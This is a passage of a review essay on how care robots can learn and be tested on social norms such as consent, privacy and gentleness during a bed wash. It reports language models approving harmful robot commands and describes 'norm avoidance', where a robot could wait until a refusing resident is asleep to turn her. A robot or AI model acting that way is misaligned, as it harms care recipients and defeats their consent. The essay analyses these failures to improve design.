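People may also teach a robot by stopping it. *MAVRL* describes a method that infers a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, rankings and stops. Someone who will never fill in a rating scale may still push a robot's hand away. PrioriTouch has shown that complaints about pressure can be used to set force limits. But a stop is hard to interpret on its own, because the person may be in pain or may just want to answer the telephone.

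### Care providers as teachers

None of these teaching experiments put a caregiver's hands on a physical robot. Researchers at Georgia Tech have designed a study that would. In Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, the teachers are people who look after older adults, either professionally or as relatives, friends or neighbours. They have no background in robotics or computer science. They guide a pair of robot arms by hand in the university's Aware Home, a house built for research, over as many as three visits:

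1. On the first visit, they practise dividing tasks into separate skills and watch videos of how an expert would do it.
2. On the second, they teach new tasks with feedback. A language model comments on whether their chosen skills will work for other tasks, and they watch the robot try out what it has learned, both physically and in augmented reality.
3. On the third, they choose their own tasks and teach those with the same feedback.

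In half of the design, a comparison group skips the first visit. The researchers will compare how many tasks the robot completes and how usable the system is. They will also measure the gap between how well people expect the robot to do and how well it does. This would help show whether teaching a robot makes people overconfident in it, as Chi and Malle's results suggest it might.

The 2026 paper sets out the plan and contains no results. The planned dataset includes the movements of the robot's joints and hands, video from two viewpoints, and audio of the participants. The audio could be the most useful part for norms, because a caregiver may explain her reasons as she guides the arm. But the feedback concerns whether a skill works, and the plan does not include a care recipient who could object. The language model already prompts participants to clarify descriptions that lack detail. Researchers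 could add prompts such as "Who else is in the room?" or "What if she says no?"

### Norms learned from text and images

Teaching a robot every norm by hand would take a long time, and most caregivers are busy. Vision-language models have already learned a good deal about manners from the text and images they were trained on. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such models apply that knowledge to everyday scenes.

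The test has 1,853 questions about 1,077 short videos filmed from a participant's viewpoint. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. The model sees five options and has to choose the best next action and the best justification for it, and identify every sensible action. The questions cover safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination and clear communication.

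The researchers used a language model to write the options. It altered details of each scene to produce actions that would be right in slightly different circumstances. The researchers then removed questions that a model could answer without the video, and two people checked each remaining question.

Humans chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. On a different test, the LUDIUS household simulations described under privacy, two models from late 2026 passed more than 80% of episodes.

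The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. Rezaei and colleagues examined 100 tasks and attributed more than 70% of errors to poor reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to misreading the scene. Better models made a larger share of their mistakes when deciding which of two norms should take priority, and humans made a larger share still. Norms often conflict in care. For example, a caregiver checking a sore on someone's hip has to uncover it and decide how long to put the check ahead of the person's modesty.

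Written descriptions were a poor substitute for seeing the scene. GPT-4o scored 39.8% when it saw frames from the video, but 21.0% when it read a detailed description written by another model. It scored 17.7% with neither, even though the researchers had removed questions that models could answer without seeing the video. A written care plan may therefore leave out much of what a robot needs to notice.

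The test also leaves out sound and shows the models only one frame per second, so they would miss both a spoken "no" and a hand that hovers for half a second. The correct answers are the ones the annotators agreed on. All the annotators were from the United States, and a resident in Osaka or Naples may expect something different.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o the five most relevant examples from their collection, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, compared with 41.3% for five random examples. On videos from a robot's viewpoint, the relevant examples raised the number of correct answers from one to five out of 11. This is encouraging, but 11 questions are far too few to rely on. A care home could perhaps keep a file of its own difficult cases and have the robot look up similar ones, without retraining the model.

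### Does this knowledge change how a robot moves?

Choosing the right answer does not move a robot's arm. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, connected the two by joining a vision-language model to a second network that turns its understanding of a scene into a path. They trained the system on millions of paths from robots, internet videos and simulations, and then added what they call cognitive data:

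- 1.2 million images on which people had outlined where it is acceptable to walk, such as pavements and crossings
- 825,000 step-by-step explanations of navigation decisions, written by another model
- 1 million general questions about images.

The researchers tested the system on a simulated robot dog in parks, streets, offices and a campus. They measured how much of its travel was on acceptable ground, as a share of distance and as a share of time. A trip scored zero on both measures if the robot failed to get within 3 metres of the goal or collided three or more times, even if it had stayed on acceptable ground.

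Adding the cognitive data raised the distance measure by 8.4 points and the time measure by 10.2. Dividing the distance measure by the success rate gives the share of acceptable ground on successful trips alone, which separates manners from navigation:

| Training data | Successful trips | Distance measure | Time measure | Acceptable ground on successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot paths | 65.0% | 58.0 | 56.7 | 89% |
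| …plus paths from internet video | 76.7% | 62.9 | 64.6 | 82% |
| …plus simulated paths | 82.2% | 69.8 | 68.2 | 85% |
| …plus cognitive data | 84.4% | 78.2 | 78.4 | 93% |
| …plus reinforcement learning | 86.1% | 82.5 | 82.9 | 96% |

The extra paths improved the distance measure only because the robot reached its goal more often. On the trips it completed, it kept to acceptable ground slightly less than before, perhaps because these now included harder trips. The cognitive data, however, made a real difference to where the robot walked. This is some of the best evidence that other kinds of data can supply what movement data lacks.

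It is less clear that reasoning filled the gap. The researchers added all three kinds of cognitive data at once, and the hand-drawn outlines mark almost exactly what the two measures count. The outlines may account for most of the improvement and the explanations for very little. Reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward for staying clear of forbidden ground also helped, but only when combined with the cognitive data. Without that data, the share of acceptable ground on successful trips stayed at 85%.

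The measures also don't capture how the robot treats people. A robot could stay on the pavement and still pass far too close to someone in a wheelchair. To get a similar benefit in care, people would have to label the things care norms concern, for instance by marking in each image which parts of the body should be covered at that moment.

Large models can also be too slow to guide a hand on someone's skin. Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025), in *SocialNav-MoE*, trained a small model to recommend how a robot should move in a social scene. It took about 0.6 seconds per recommendation, while GPT-4o took nearly five. The small model's recommendations also matched the reference answers better on 60 test images, but the researchers had trained it on answers from the same collection. They also scored recommendations by similarity of wording and meaning, so "turn slowly to the left" could score well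 against "turn slowly to the right" even when only one of them avoids the person.

### The spirit of a norm

In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot stopped on a kerb ramp at a crossing and blocked someone in a wheelchair from getting off the road. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) use the case to argue that learning a norm takes more than learning what people usually do. The robot was arguably following a sensible norm of waiting until it could cross, but that norm was never meant to keep someone stuck in the road when the ramp is their only way out.

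The robot missed what they call the spirit of a norm, the unstated purposes and limits that competent people respect when circumstances change. A care robot that has learned to keep a woman covered could make the same kind of mistake by leaving a soaking wet sheet over her while she shivers.

Their case against learning the spirit of a norm from behaviour alone goes roughly as follows:

1. Observed behaviour fits many different norms, as in the argument from ambiguity.
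2. The situations in which a norm applies may have no single feature in common. People pay for goods at counters, desks and self-service machines, and a clerk may ask them to pay outside. A learner that looks for one shared feature will therefore go wrong in new places.
3. People who keep to the letter of a norm and miss its spirit rarely get clear disapproval. Others may just roll their eyes, which is a weak signal to learn from.
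4. A learner therefore needs explicit concepts and reasons as well as data, so that it can work out what to do in a new situation and explain why.

Arnold and Scheutz doubt that human ratings would solve the problem. They ask whether it would take 100, 1,000 or more rated examples to teach a robot to "show her some respect". An explanation can be much quicker. If a shop manager tells a cleaning robot, "Clean another aisle, this one is not safe", a robot that understands the reason can adapt at once, even if the aisle has a kind of spill it has never encountered.

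Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot without understanding will not behave properly in situations unlike those it has observed, so understanding matters even if we care only about behaviour. That seems right for a system trained only on behaviour.

A better reply is that the training data for pretrained models also includes countless explanations of why people queue, knock and give way. A current model would very likely produce the answer that a robot should move off the ramp to let a wheelchair user through, even without having been shown that case. The models in LUDIUS could also follow household rules that someone had just given them. Arnold and Scheutz themselves want to combine explicit reasoning with learning from data, and a pretrained model may supply more of the reasoning than seemed likely in 2023. Their argument is still strong against motion recordings, which contain no reasons.

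In later, more formal work, *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little use expert demonstrations to infer which actions may be obligatory or merely permitted in a given situation. The robot must then take the obligatory ones, which leaves it much less to learn by trial and error. The robot gets an explicit rule that people can inspect, but it could still mistake a shared habit for an obligation.

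Responding to reasons also creates a risk, because people can give bad ones. Arnold and Scheutz cite an account by the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza of how people excuse breaking norms, for example by claiming that nobody is hurt or that something more important is at stake. A son who wants his mother washed before visitors arrive might tell the robot that she always says no and doesn't mean it, and he may be right. A robot that can take reasons into account may use his claim to justify washing her against her will, whereas one that can't will ignore him.

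### When a model knows better and does it anyway

A model that can recognise a breach of a norm may still commit it, as GPT-5 did in the privacy tests described earlier. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) looked at more dangerous failures in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asking language models whether a robot should, and could, carry out various harmful commands.

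According to a Carnegie Mellon University announcement (Lindahl, 2025), the models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away someone's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids compare losing them to having a leg broken. Several models also judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to photograph someone in the shower without consent, though any of the models could probably have explained why that is wrong.

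A model failed if it rated even one harmful command as acceptable or feasible, or one impossible task as feasible. Azeem and colleagues compare this to testing an aircraft part, where a single early failure grounds the aircraft until engineers have fixed the cause. Such a strict standard makes sense for a machine that can hurt people, but "feasible" is an awkward criterion. A robot with a camera can take a photograph in a bathroom, so rating that command as feasible does not necessarily mean accepting it. Rating a harmful command as acceptable is therefore more troubling than rating it as feasible.

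The models' answers also showed prejudice. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 how close various people would want a robot to come. "Far" was its most likely answer only for an autistic person, though it also gave that answer a high probability for someone described as mute. When choosing a robot's facial expression, it picked pity for blind and mute people in one version of the test. It also rated blind, mute and paralysed people as less trustworthy to work with. Many care recipients have such disabilities. A robot guided by these answers might keep its distance from someone who can't speak and look sorry for her without finding out what she wants, mistakes that recordings of a good caregiver would not contain.

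These results come from old models. Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024), an entry in a software vendor's database of model failures, lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The tests also assessed the models' answers to prompts, not the behaviour of a physical robot. The results are good evidence that fluent knowledge of norms does not guarantee good decisions, but weak evidence about how often a model from late 2026 would approve the same commands. Measuring that would require repeating the tests on current models, preferably ones that control a robot.

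Lindahl reports that the researchers do not want a language model to be the only system controlling a robot in settings such as caregiving. A separate program could block certain actions, such as taking away a mobility aid, regardless of the model's output. But a caregiver who helps someone from a wheelchair into bed has to move the wheelchair out of the way, and then leaves it where the person can reach it or where they know someone will bring it back. An absolute ban would stop a robot from doing the same, so the program would have to let the robot move the wheelchair but require it to leave the wheelchair in one of those places.

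## Writing care norms as requirements

A rule about where to leave a wheelchair is already a specification, because an engineer can check whether the robot followed it. "Treat residents with dignity" is much harder to check, because two people watching the same bed bath could disagree about whether the robot treated the resident with dignity, and neither could prove the other wrong.

### What a specification contains

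A usable specification of a care norm has seven parts. For keeping someone covered during a wash, they might be:

- **Trigger** (when the norm applies): she is undressed for a wash.
- **Act** (what the robot must or must not do): it must cover the parts it is not washing.
- **Variable** (what to measure): the number of body regions uncovered.
- **Limit**: one.
- **Exceptions**: the sheet is soaked, or a nurse is checking her skin.
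- **Priority** (which norm wins in a conflict): below consent, above keeping a distance.
- **Waiver** (who may set the norm aside): she can, for herself.

If the requirement left out the exceptions, the robot would leave a soaked sheet over her. Without the waiver, either she could not have the sheet taken off on a hot day or anyone could tell the robot to remove it.

Formal models of norms usually have fewer parts. Malle and colleagues' *D(A, C)* has only an action, a context and a strength. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, add the uncertainty of whoever is learning the norm:

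$$N = D_C^{[\alpha,\beta]}\,A$$

Here *D* is "obligatory", "permitted" or "forbidden". The number α measures how much evidence supports the norm, and β is 1 minus the evidence against it. In the researchers' library example, the obligation to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], while the ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6] because the evidence for it is mixed and fairly limited.

A learner with no evidence starts with the interval [0, 1]. Each new source moves both ends part of the way towards 1 if it endorses the norm, or towards 0 if it doesn't. Suppose each caregiver's answer moves them a fifth of the way. Two caregivers say that a robot must ask before washing someone's hair, and a third says it doesn't have to. The interval goes from [0, 1] to [0.2, 1], then [0.36, 1], then [0.29, 0.80]. Each answer narrows the interval by a fifth, whatever the answer is, so after ten answers it is about 0.11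 wide.

A narrow interval around 0.5 means that the staff disagree, so the robot should find out what this resident wants, whereas a wide interval means that too few people have been asked. A single probability of 0.5 would not distinguish these cases. Sarathy and colleagues also weight each source separately, and the weight can reflect how reliably the source identifies the context. The interval describes only the norm, so the robot must separately estimate whether the norm's trigger holds now, such as whether the resident is awake.

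In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) write norms in terms of roles, such as "a buyer must pay with cash". An engineer then lists which people, robots and objects fill each role in a particular building, so the same norm can be reused in another building. Behaviour can fulfil a norm, violate it or be neutral. Under "ask before washing", a robot that washes someone without asking violates the norm, and one that never washes anyone is neutral.

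Like the consent formula, this notation needs careful checking. Its definition of "before" requires all asking to come before any washing. A robot that asks about an arm, washes it, asks about a leg and washes that would therefore count as neutral, even though a good caregiver would do the same. Writing a separate norm for each body part would fix this.

A specification also has to connect sensor readings to the facts in its rules. Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis on robots and other agents that learn under norms, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses "counts as" rules for this. For example, if the person receiving care pushes the robot's hand away, that counts as a refusal unless she is reaching for the towel. Much of a caregiver's tacit knowledge probably belongs in these rules.

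### A bed wash in full

The following table specifies one norm of each kind for an assisted bed wash. The force limits are based on the forces therapists typically used on manikins. The other numbers are examples, and a care home would have to agree on the actual values with its residents. Preventing serious injury has priority 1, above all four norms.

| Norm and priority | Trigger | Requirement | Exceptions | Who may waive it |
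|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference (2) | the robot is about to touch a new part of her body | ask, wait up to 20 seconds, and touch only after a yes that she has not withdrawn | none | only she can, for example with one yes for the whole wash |
| Gentleness (3) | the cloth is on her skin | press with at most 2 N | up to 30 N, with a broad surface, while turning her | she can ask for firmer pressure, up to the safety cap |
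| Privacy (4) | she is undressed | uncover at most one of six body regions at a time | the sheet is soaked, or a nurse is checking her skin | she can, for herself only |
| Personal space (5) | the robot has no task that requires contact | stay at least 1.2 m away | the room is too small | she can call it closer |

Sensors can check only part of this.

| Norm | Measured directly | Needs a proxy | Resists measurement |
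|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | whether the robot asked, how long it waited, how fast it stopped | her answer, from speech, nods or pushing | whether she understood the question and felt free to refuse |
| Gentleness | force, speed and contact area | pain, from wincing or pulling away | whether the touch felt considerate |
| Privacy | which regions are uncovered, and for how long | who could see her, from doors, curtains and people's positions | whether she felt humiliated |
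| Personal space | the distance between the robot and her body | discomfort, from stiffening or turning away | whether she felt crowded |

The direct measurements mostly concern what the robot did, while the purpose of each norm concerns how the person receiving care experienced it. Proxies capture that experience only partly. For instance, Parkinson's disease can make a person's face less expressive, so a robot that infers pain from grimaces might keep hurting someone who has it.

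### An urgent turn without consent

Suppose she is lying on her back, halfway through the wash, when she starts to vomit. She could choke unless the robot turns her onto her side at once. But she has agreed only to have her arm washed, and she can't answer a question now.

| Option | Serious injury | Consent | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, and wait for an answer | likely | kept | kept |
| Turn her and let the sheet fall | prevented | one breach | one breach |
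| Turn her and hold the sheet in place | prevented | one breach | kept |
| Turn her, hold the sheet, then wash her back | prevented | two breaches | kept |

Applying the priorities in order resolves the conflict. The robot can't wait, because it must prevent injury. It also can't wash her back without her consent, because the emergency justified only the turn. Of the two remaining options, the robot chooses the one that protects her privacy, so it turns her and holds the sheet.

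Strict priorities work badly when the robot is unsure of the danger. Waiting almost always carries some tiny risk, so a robot that ranked any extra risk of injury above consent would almost never wait for an answer. Alcaraz describes a selection method that avoids this by setting a threshold for each goal. The robot goes through its goals in order of priority and discards every option that misses the threshold for that goal. If all the options miss it, the robot keeps the best one for that goal.

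With a threshold of 5% for serious injury, waiting would pass if the risk were 1%, and the robot would then choose to wait on the basis of consent. If the risk were 60%, waiting would fail. The threshold determines how readily the robot overrides her, so the engineers should not choose it alone.

The specification could instead have made emergencies an exception to the consent norm. The robot would turn her either way, but under an exception the turn would not count as a breach. According to Alcaraz, logicians have interpreted such cases both ways. Treating the turn as a justified breach seems better for consent, because it gives the robot something to explain to her afterwards and the staff something to review.

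### Making a learned policy follow the specification

The simplest method is to reduce the robot's reward each time it breaks a norm during training. This suits norms that are a matter of degree, such as pressing lightly. Tomic and colleagues generate the rewards automatically from written norms, so engineers do not have to design each one by hand. A policy trained only to copy demonstrations has no reward to reduce, so it would need a further round of training.

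A robot can outweigh a penalty with rewards earned elsewhere. Suppose it gets 1 point for each of six body regions it cleans and loses 5 for washing someone who has refused. Washing that person earns a total of 1 point, while leaving them alone earns 0. A penalty of 10 would fix this case, but Alcaraz points out that if the possible reward is unlimited, no penalty is sure to be large enough.

Cancelling the reward after a breach doesn't work either. If the robot is about to lose 10 points for spilling the washbasin, breaching a norm would cancel that loss. And once the reward is zero, a second breach adds no penalty.

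In a bed bath the reward is limited, so a large enough penalty could work. The more practical danger is probably that a robot that is unsure whether it heard "yes" will learn never to wash anyone.

A filter leaves the policy unchanged and blocks forbidden actions just before the robot takes them. It works with a cloned policy, needs no retraining and makes it easy to see why the robot stopped. It is the natural choice for a flat ban, such as never recording images during a wash.

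But a filter that checks one action at a time doesn't consider what the action will lead to, as the washroom example under privacy showed. Alcaraz makes this criticism of Jiminy, an earlier design that selects permitted actions in advance and can't handle uncertain outcomes. In a bed bath, a filter would let the robot uncover and wet the person's arm even if the towel is across the room. A filter also can't supply an action that the policy never learned. If the policy hasn't learned to pull up a blanket, blocking every other action only stops the robot.

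The third method is to plan so as to minimise the cost of violations. In the design that Alcaraz builds on, the robot learns two estimates for each action. One is the reward it can expect, and the other is the number of violations:

$$Q_V(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n} V_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\; a_0=a\Big]$$

*V_t* is the number of violations at step *t*, and *n* is the last step of the task. The robot discards actions with too many expected violations and chooses the one with the highest reward from the rest, so a high reward can't outweigh a violation. If leaving her wet and uncovered counts as a violation, the robot will learn to fetch the towel first.

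The sum counts later violations as much as earlier ones, which Alcaraz recommends for tasks that end. With a discount of 10% per step, a violation certain to happen 20 steps later would add only 0.12 to the sum instead of 1. Engineers can also give norms different weights. Many small violations can then outweigh a serious one, which a strict order of priorities would not allow.

The thesis adds a way to decide whether a norm applies. It uses software models of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, to generate arguments for and against exceptions. In its example, cars may not stop on the road, but a taxi may stop to pick up a passenger unless there is a parking space nearby. In a care home, the models could represent residents, staff and regulators.

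An operator can also switch a norm on or off by hand, which is one way to implement a waiver. This creates a security risk, so Alcaraz suggests protecting the most sensitive norms from any override. But nobody can add a new norm without retraining the robot. If a resident later decides that her hair is off limits, the robot can follow this rule only if its training included such a norm.

The method has other weaknesses. The robot learns its estimates by trial and error, so for care it would have to practise on simulated people whose reactions engineers have to invent. Alcaraz tested the design on a simulated taxi. The thresholds are also hard to justify, and the robot may learn what the thesis calls norm avoidance, in which it technically complies with a norm by making the norm stop applying.

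Suppose the specification lets the robot turn residents without asking while they are asleep. A robot that minimises violations could learn to wait until a woman who usually refuses is asleep and then turn her, without breaking any written rule. This is one reason the consent norm in the table has no exceptions. Writing rules more carefully would help, but Alcaraz doubts it would be enough, because conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in the history of computing.

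### What current standards require

The main published standard for these robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people, and ISO last confirmed it in 2020. Its clauses deal with hazards such as batteries, noise, collisions and incorrect autonomous decisions. Elderly people are among the most likely users, but in the introduction ISO leaves more complete numerical data for them to future editions.

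A second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The 2024 draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety". That draft adds a clause on data privacy and has one on mental stress, but no heading mentions consent or dignity. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits. Washing a woman who had just told the robot to stop would therefore still be "allowed" if the manufacturer permitted that contact.

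IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports another objection to the update. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, says it sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft does include some example tests, but they concern matters such as braking distance and boarding lifts.

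Limits on contact come from factory robotics. *Robots and robotic devices -- Collaborative robots* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016) applies only to industrial robots, though its principles can be useful elsewhere. ISO has since moved that document's safety requirements into ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which gives the contact limits in a non-binding annex. This standard excludes healthcare, service robots and lifting people, so it does not apply to a robot that gives bed baths. In June 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard for contact limits, *Collaborative Safety*.

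These limits also serve a different purpose from the gentleness norm. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that researchers base them on the point where pressure becomes painful or where injury begins, such as swelling or a small bruise, so a robot can stay below them and still be rough. The measuring techniques are more useful than the limits themselves. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) describes how to measure force and pressure when a robot touches a person, and engineers could adapt its methods to a limit of 2 N.

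The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 63310, *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025), comes closer to everyday care. It covers how well "active assisted living" (AAL) robots help people live independently at home, and leaves safety to other standards. It has sections on monitoring, communication, mobility and data privacy, but again none on consent or dignity.

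The IEC covers ethics in a separate document, *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), which aims to give developers of assisted-living systems guidelines they can use as checklists and discusses how care recipients' abilities change over time. This is closer to what a care norm needs, but a checklist item such as "respect the person's wishes" still has no trigger, variable or limit. A report described in Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* calls for national ethical guidelines in Britain and safety standards designed for homes.

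A manufacturer could therefore follow all of these standards without having specified how its robot asks permission or what it does after a refusal.

### Does writing a norm down distort it?

The bed-wash table sets a fixed wait of 20 seconds, where an experienced caregiver would say "it depends." A woman with dementia who needs 40 seconds to find her words would not have time to say yes. Someone who answers at once by raising an eyebrow would have to wait for the robot to understand.

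The number can also become a target. A robot that minimises how long someone is uncovered can halve that time by washing twice as fast, which is probably rougher and more frightening. Staff may also come to regard a robot that meets every limit as considerate, even when a resident dreads it.

These distortions are real, but leaving the norm unwritten does not avoid them. A policy cloned from demonstrators who usually waited three seconds will also wait about three seconds, but nobody chose that limit and nobody can find it by reading the policy. If a written requirement sets the limit at 20 seconds, a resident's daughter can object to it and the care home can change it.

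A written norm does less harm when it sets limits on the robot's behavior than when it is treated as a complete description of good care. For example, the specification can require the robot to wait at least 20 seconds for an answer and let it wait longer if the person seems to be forming one. When a nurse sees the robot follow every rule and still treat someone badly, the nurse can add the case as an exception. The list of exceptions will never be complete, because part of the norm stays tacit.

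How much a gap in a written norm matters depends on what is missing. A force limit and a way to complain probably cover most of what a robot needs to respect about pressure on the skin. Consent is harder to specify, because making the robot wait longer for an answer can't establish whether a confused woman understood the question. The specification for her care should name a person for the robot to call.

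## Testing whether a robot keeps care norms

If a nurse adds an exception only after a robot has treated someone badly during a wash, it comes too late for that person, so developers would rather find such cases earlier. For robots that learn from demonstrations, the most common score is probably how closely the robot's path matches a person's.

### Closeness to a demonstrated path

One way to compare two paths is the Hausdorff distance. For each point *p* on the demonstrated path *D*, find the nearest point *q* on the robot's path *B*, and note the largest of these gaps. Then do the same starting from the robot's path, and keep the larger result:

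$$d(B,D)=\max\Big\{\max_{p\in D}\,\min_{q\in B}\|p-q\|,\;\; \max_{q\in B}\,\min_{p\in D}\|p-q\|\Big\}$$

A distance of 0.5 m means that neither path ever strays more than 0.5 m from the other.

*Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (Raj, Hu and colleagues, 2023) calls a robot's planned path "socially compliant" if it stays within a small distance of the demonstrated path. The study replayed the SCAND recordings of remotely operated robots among pedestrians and gave four conventional planners a goal 10 m ahead on the demonstrated path. With a threshold of 1 m, an ordinary planner with no social rules passed in more than 80% of scenes. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) reports a pass rate of about 75% for two planners designed to consider people. The ordinary planner passed in only 60% of scenes when it had an extra layer that steers it away from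 people.

The robot scored worse with the extra layer, but it seems more likely that the score doesn't measure politeness than that the robot became less polite. A robot that gives people more room than the demonstrator did scores worse because it moves away from the demonstrated path.

Suppose a person stands in the middle of the corridor and the demonstrator walks in a straight line 0.8 m to the person's left. A robot that drives straight through the person is 0.8 m from the demonstration and passes. A robot that goes by 0.8 m to the person's right is 1.6 m from the demonstration and fails. Counting collisions separately would catch the first robot, but the second would still fail. Raj and colleagues concede in a footnote that the demonstration may not be the only acceptable behaviour.

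The Hausdorff distance also leaves out time, force and everything the other person does, so a robot can get a perfect score while breaking any of the four norms. A robot that knocks and waits for an answer can trace the same path as one that enters without knocking. A cloth can follow the same line along an arm whether it presses with 2 N or 30 N. If a woman says "stop" and the robot carries on, its hand still matches a demonstration in which nobody said stop. If her wheelchair is now parked beside yesterday's path, a robot that repeats that path exactly will pass too close to her.

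#### The planner comparison in ACME

Marpally and colleagues ran a similar analysis on ACME, SCAND and MuSoHu, with goals 5 m ahead. The planner's Hausdorff distance from the demonstrations was similar across all three datasets, although they had expected it to stray further in ACME's more crowded scenes. But the planner failed twice as often per minute on ACME as on SCAND, the next hardest dataset, and four times as often per 5 m of travel.

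A failed attempt presumably leaves no path to compare, which would explain how the distances stayed the same even though the robot got stuck far more often. The failures are also weak evidence about manners, because they usually happened when a pedestrian was standing on the spot the researchers had chosen as the goal. The demonstrator reached that spot a few seconds later, after the person had moved. A considerate robot would head towards it and wait.

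#### What the score is good for

Path similarity is an easy way to check whether a software update has changed a robot's behaviour. If the robot's route past the same empty bed shifts by half a metre overnight, someone should find out why.

Comparing planners with demonstrations also helps find difficult scenes. In about 5% of the SCAND scenes, the planners were more than 3 m from the demonstration. Raj and colleagues looked at 50 of these and found that they often needed social reasoning, such as approaching a queue slowly and expecting people to make room. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict where the ordinary planner would stray from the demonstrator, and switched to a cloned policy in those places.

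The team tested this combined system on a wheeled robot and a robot dog, in three situations each, with ten people per situation. It had the highest average rating in four of the six comparisons and came a close second in the other two. The cloned policy alone had stayed closer to the SCAND demonstrations than the ordinary planner, but when it drove the wheeled robot through an intersection, people rated it 2.49 on average, compared with 3.98 for the planner. The cloned policy had already done badly on new demonstrations that the team staged in a laboratory, so a good match with familiar recordings is little evidence of how a robot will behave in an unfamiliar room.

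### Principles and measures

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight principles for robots that move among people: safety, comfort, legibility (others can tell what the robot is about to do), politeness, social competency (following local conventions), understanding others, proactivity and fitting the context. Context determines how much the other seven matter. For example, a robot that brings an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one that delivers the post in the same hospital.

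No single number covers all this, so they recommend reporting many measures. These are the most relevant to care:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | the smallest gap between the robot and a person during a trip | whether the robot had a reason to be close |
| Time too close | the share of the trip spent within a set distance, such as 0.5 m | whether the person could step back |
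| Time to collision | the seconds until contact if both kept going straight | whether the person saw the robot coming |
| Delay to others | how long people take to reach their goals with the robot there, minus how long they take without it | whether the delay mattered |
| Ratings | questionnaires for the people who met the robot | people who cannot fill them in |

Tests of care robots should use the delay measure more often. A ten-second delay matters little to a nurse carrying tea but a great deal to one running to an emergency. For the person in bed, the delay that matters is how long she lies wet and uncovered while the robot plans what to do.

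Results also depend on which trips the researchers count. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) follows these guidelines but calculates its social measures only for trips on which the robot reached its goal, because it reports collisions and time-outs separately. That is defensible for corridors, but in a bed wash it would hide the worst breaches of privacy. If a robot completed 95 of 100 washes with only one body region uncovered at a time and abandoned the other five with the person naked, it would still get a perfect privacy score, because only the completed washes would count.

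#### Do the measures agree with people?

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people animated top-down views of 24 real trips by a wheeled robot. The viewers rated how unobtrusive, friendly, smooth and far-sighted the robot was. The researchers sorted the trips into two groups using these ratings, then sorted them again using 11 numerical measures. The two groupings matched no better than chance, scoring −0.04 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance-level agreement.

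A subset of five measures, mostly about distance and speed, scored 0.54. But the researchers tried all 2,047 possible subsets on only 24 trips, so some would probably have fitted well by luck. Closest distance, tested alone, did correlate with several of the ratings. Smoothness was the quality the measures captured least well.

Researchers can also use people's ratings to train a model that scores new trips. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, using 4,402 scored trips, most of them simulated. On trips the model had not seen, its scores correlated with people's at 0.80. The robot's closest distance to a person correlated with people's scores at only 0.01, but at 0.40 when the researchers compared rankings instead of values. That difference would make sense if people dislike a robot coming very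 close but don't care about extra distance beyond that.

The team kept the answers of 22 of its 49 raters. It dropped some raters for contradicting themselves or skipping control questions, and others for differing too much from the average opinion. This filtering removes careless answers, but in a study of care it might also remove a rater whose opinion differs because they use a wheelchair.

### Who should rate the robot

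Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that people who watch moving shapes on a screen never share a room with the robot. Francis and colleagues regard ratings by people who directly experience the robot as the gold standard. During a bed wash, several people might experience the robot directly, and they would probably notice different things.

| Rater | Well placed to judge | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
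| Bystander, such as a visitor | distance, speed, whether the robot is in the way | pressure, pain, what the person agreed to |
| Clinician | technique, risk of injury, overlooked signs of pain or refusal | how the touch felt |
| Care recipient | pain, embarrassment, whether she felt free to refuse | hazards she cannot see, intrusions on her neighbour |

If a patient says a robot's wash hurt, the robot was not gentle, even if a clinician says it was. But her rating shouldn't be the only test, because she may be happy with a robot that films the patient in the next bed, or that turns her in a way that will eventually injure her shoulder.

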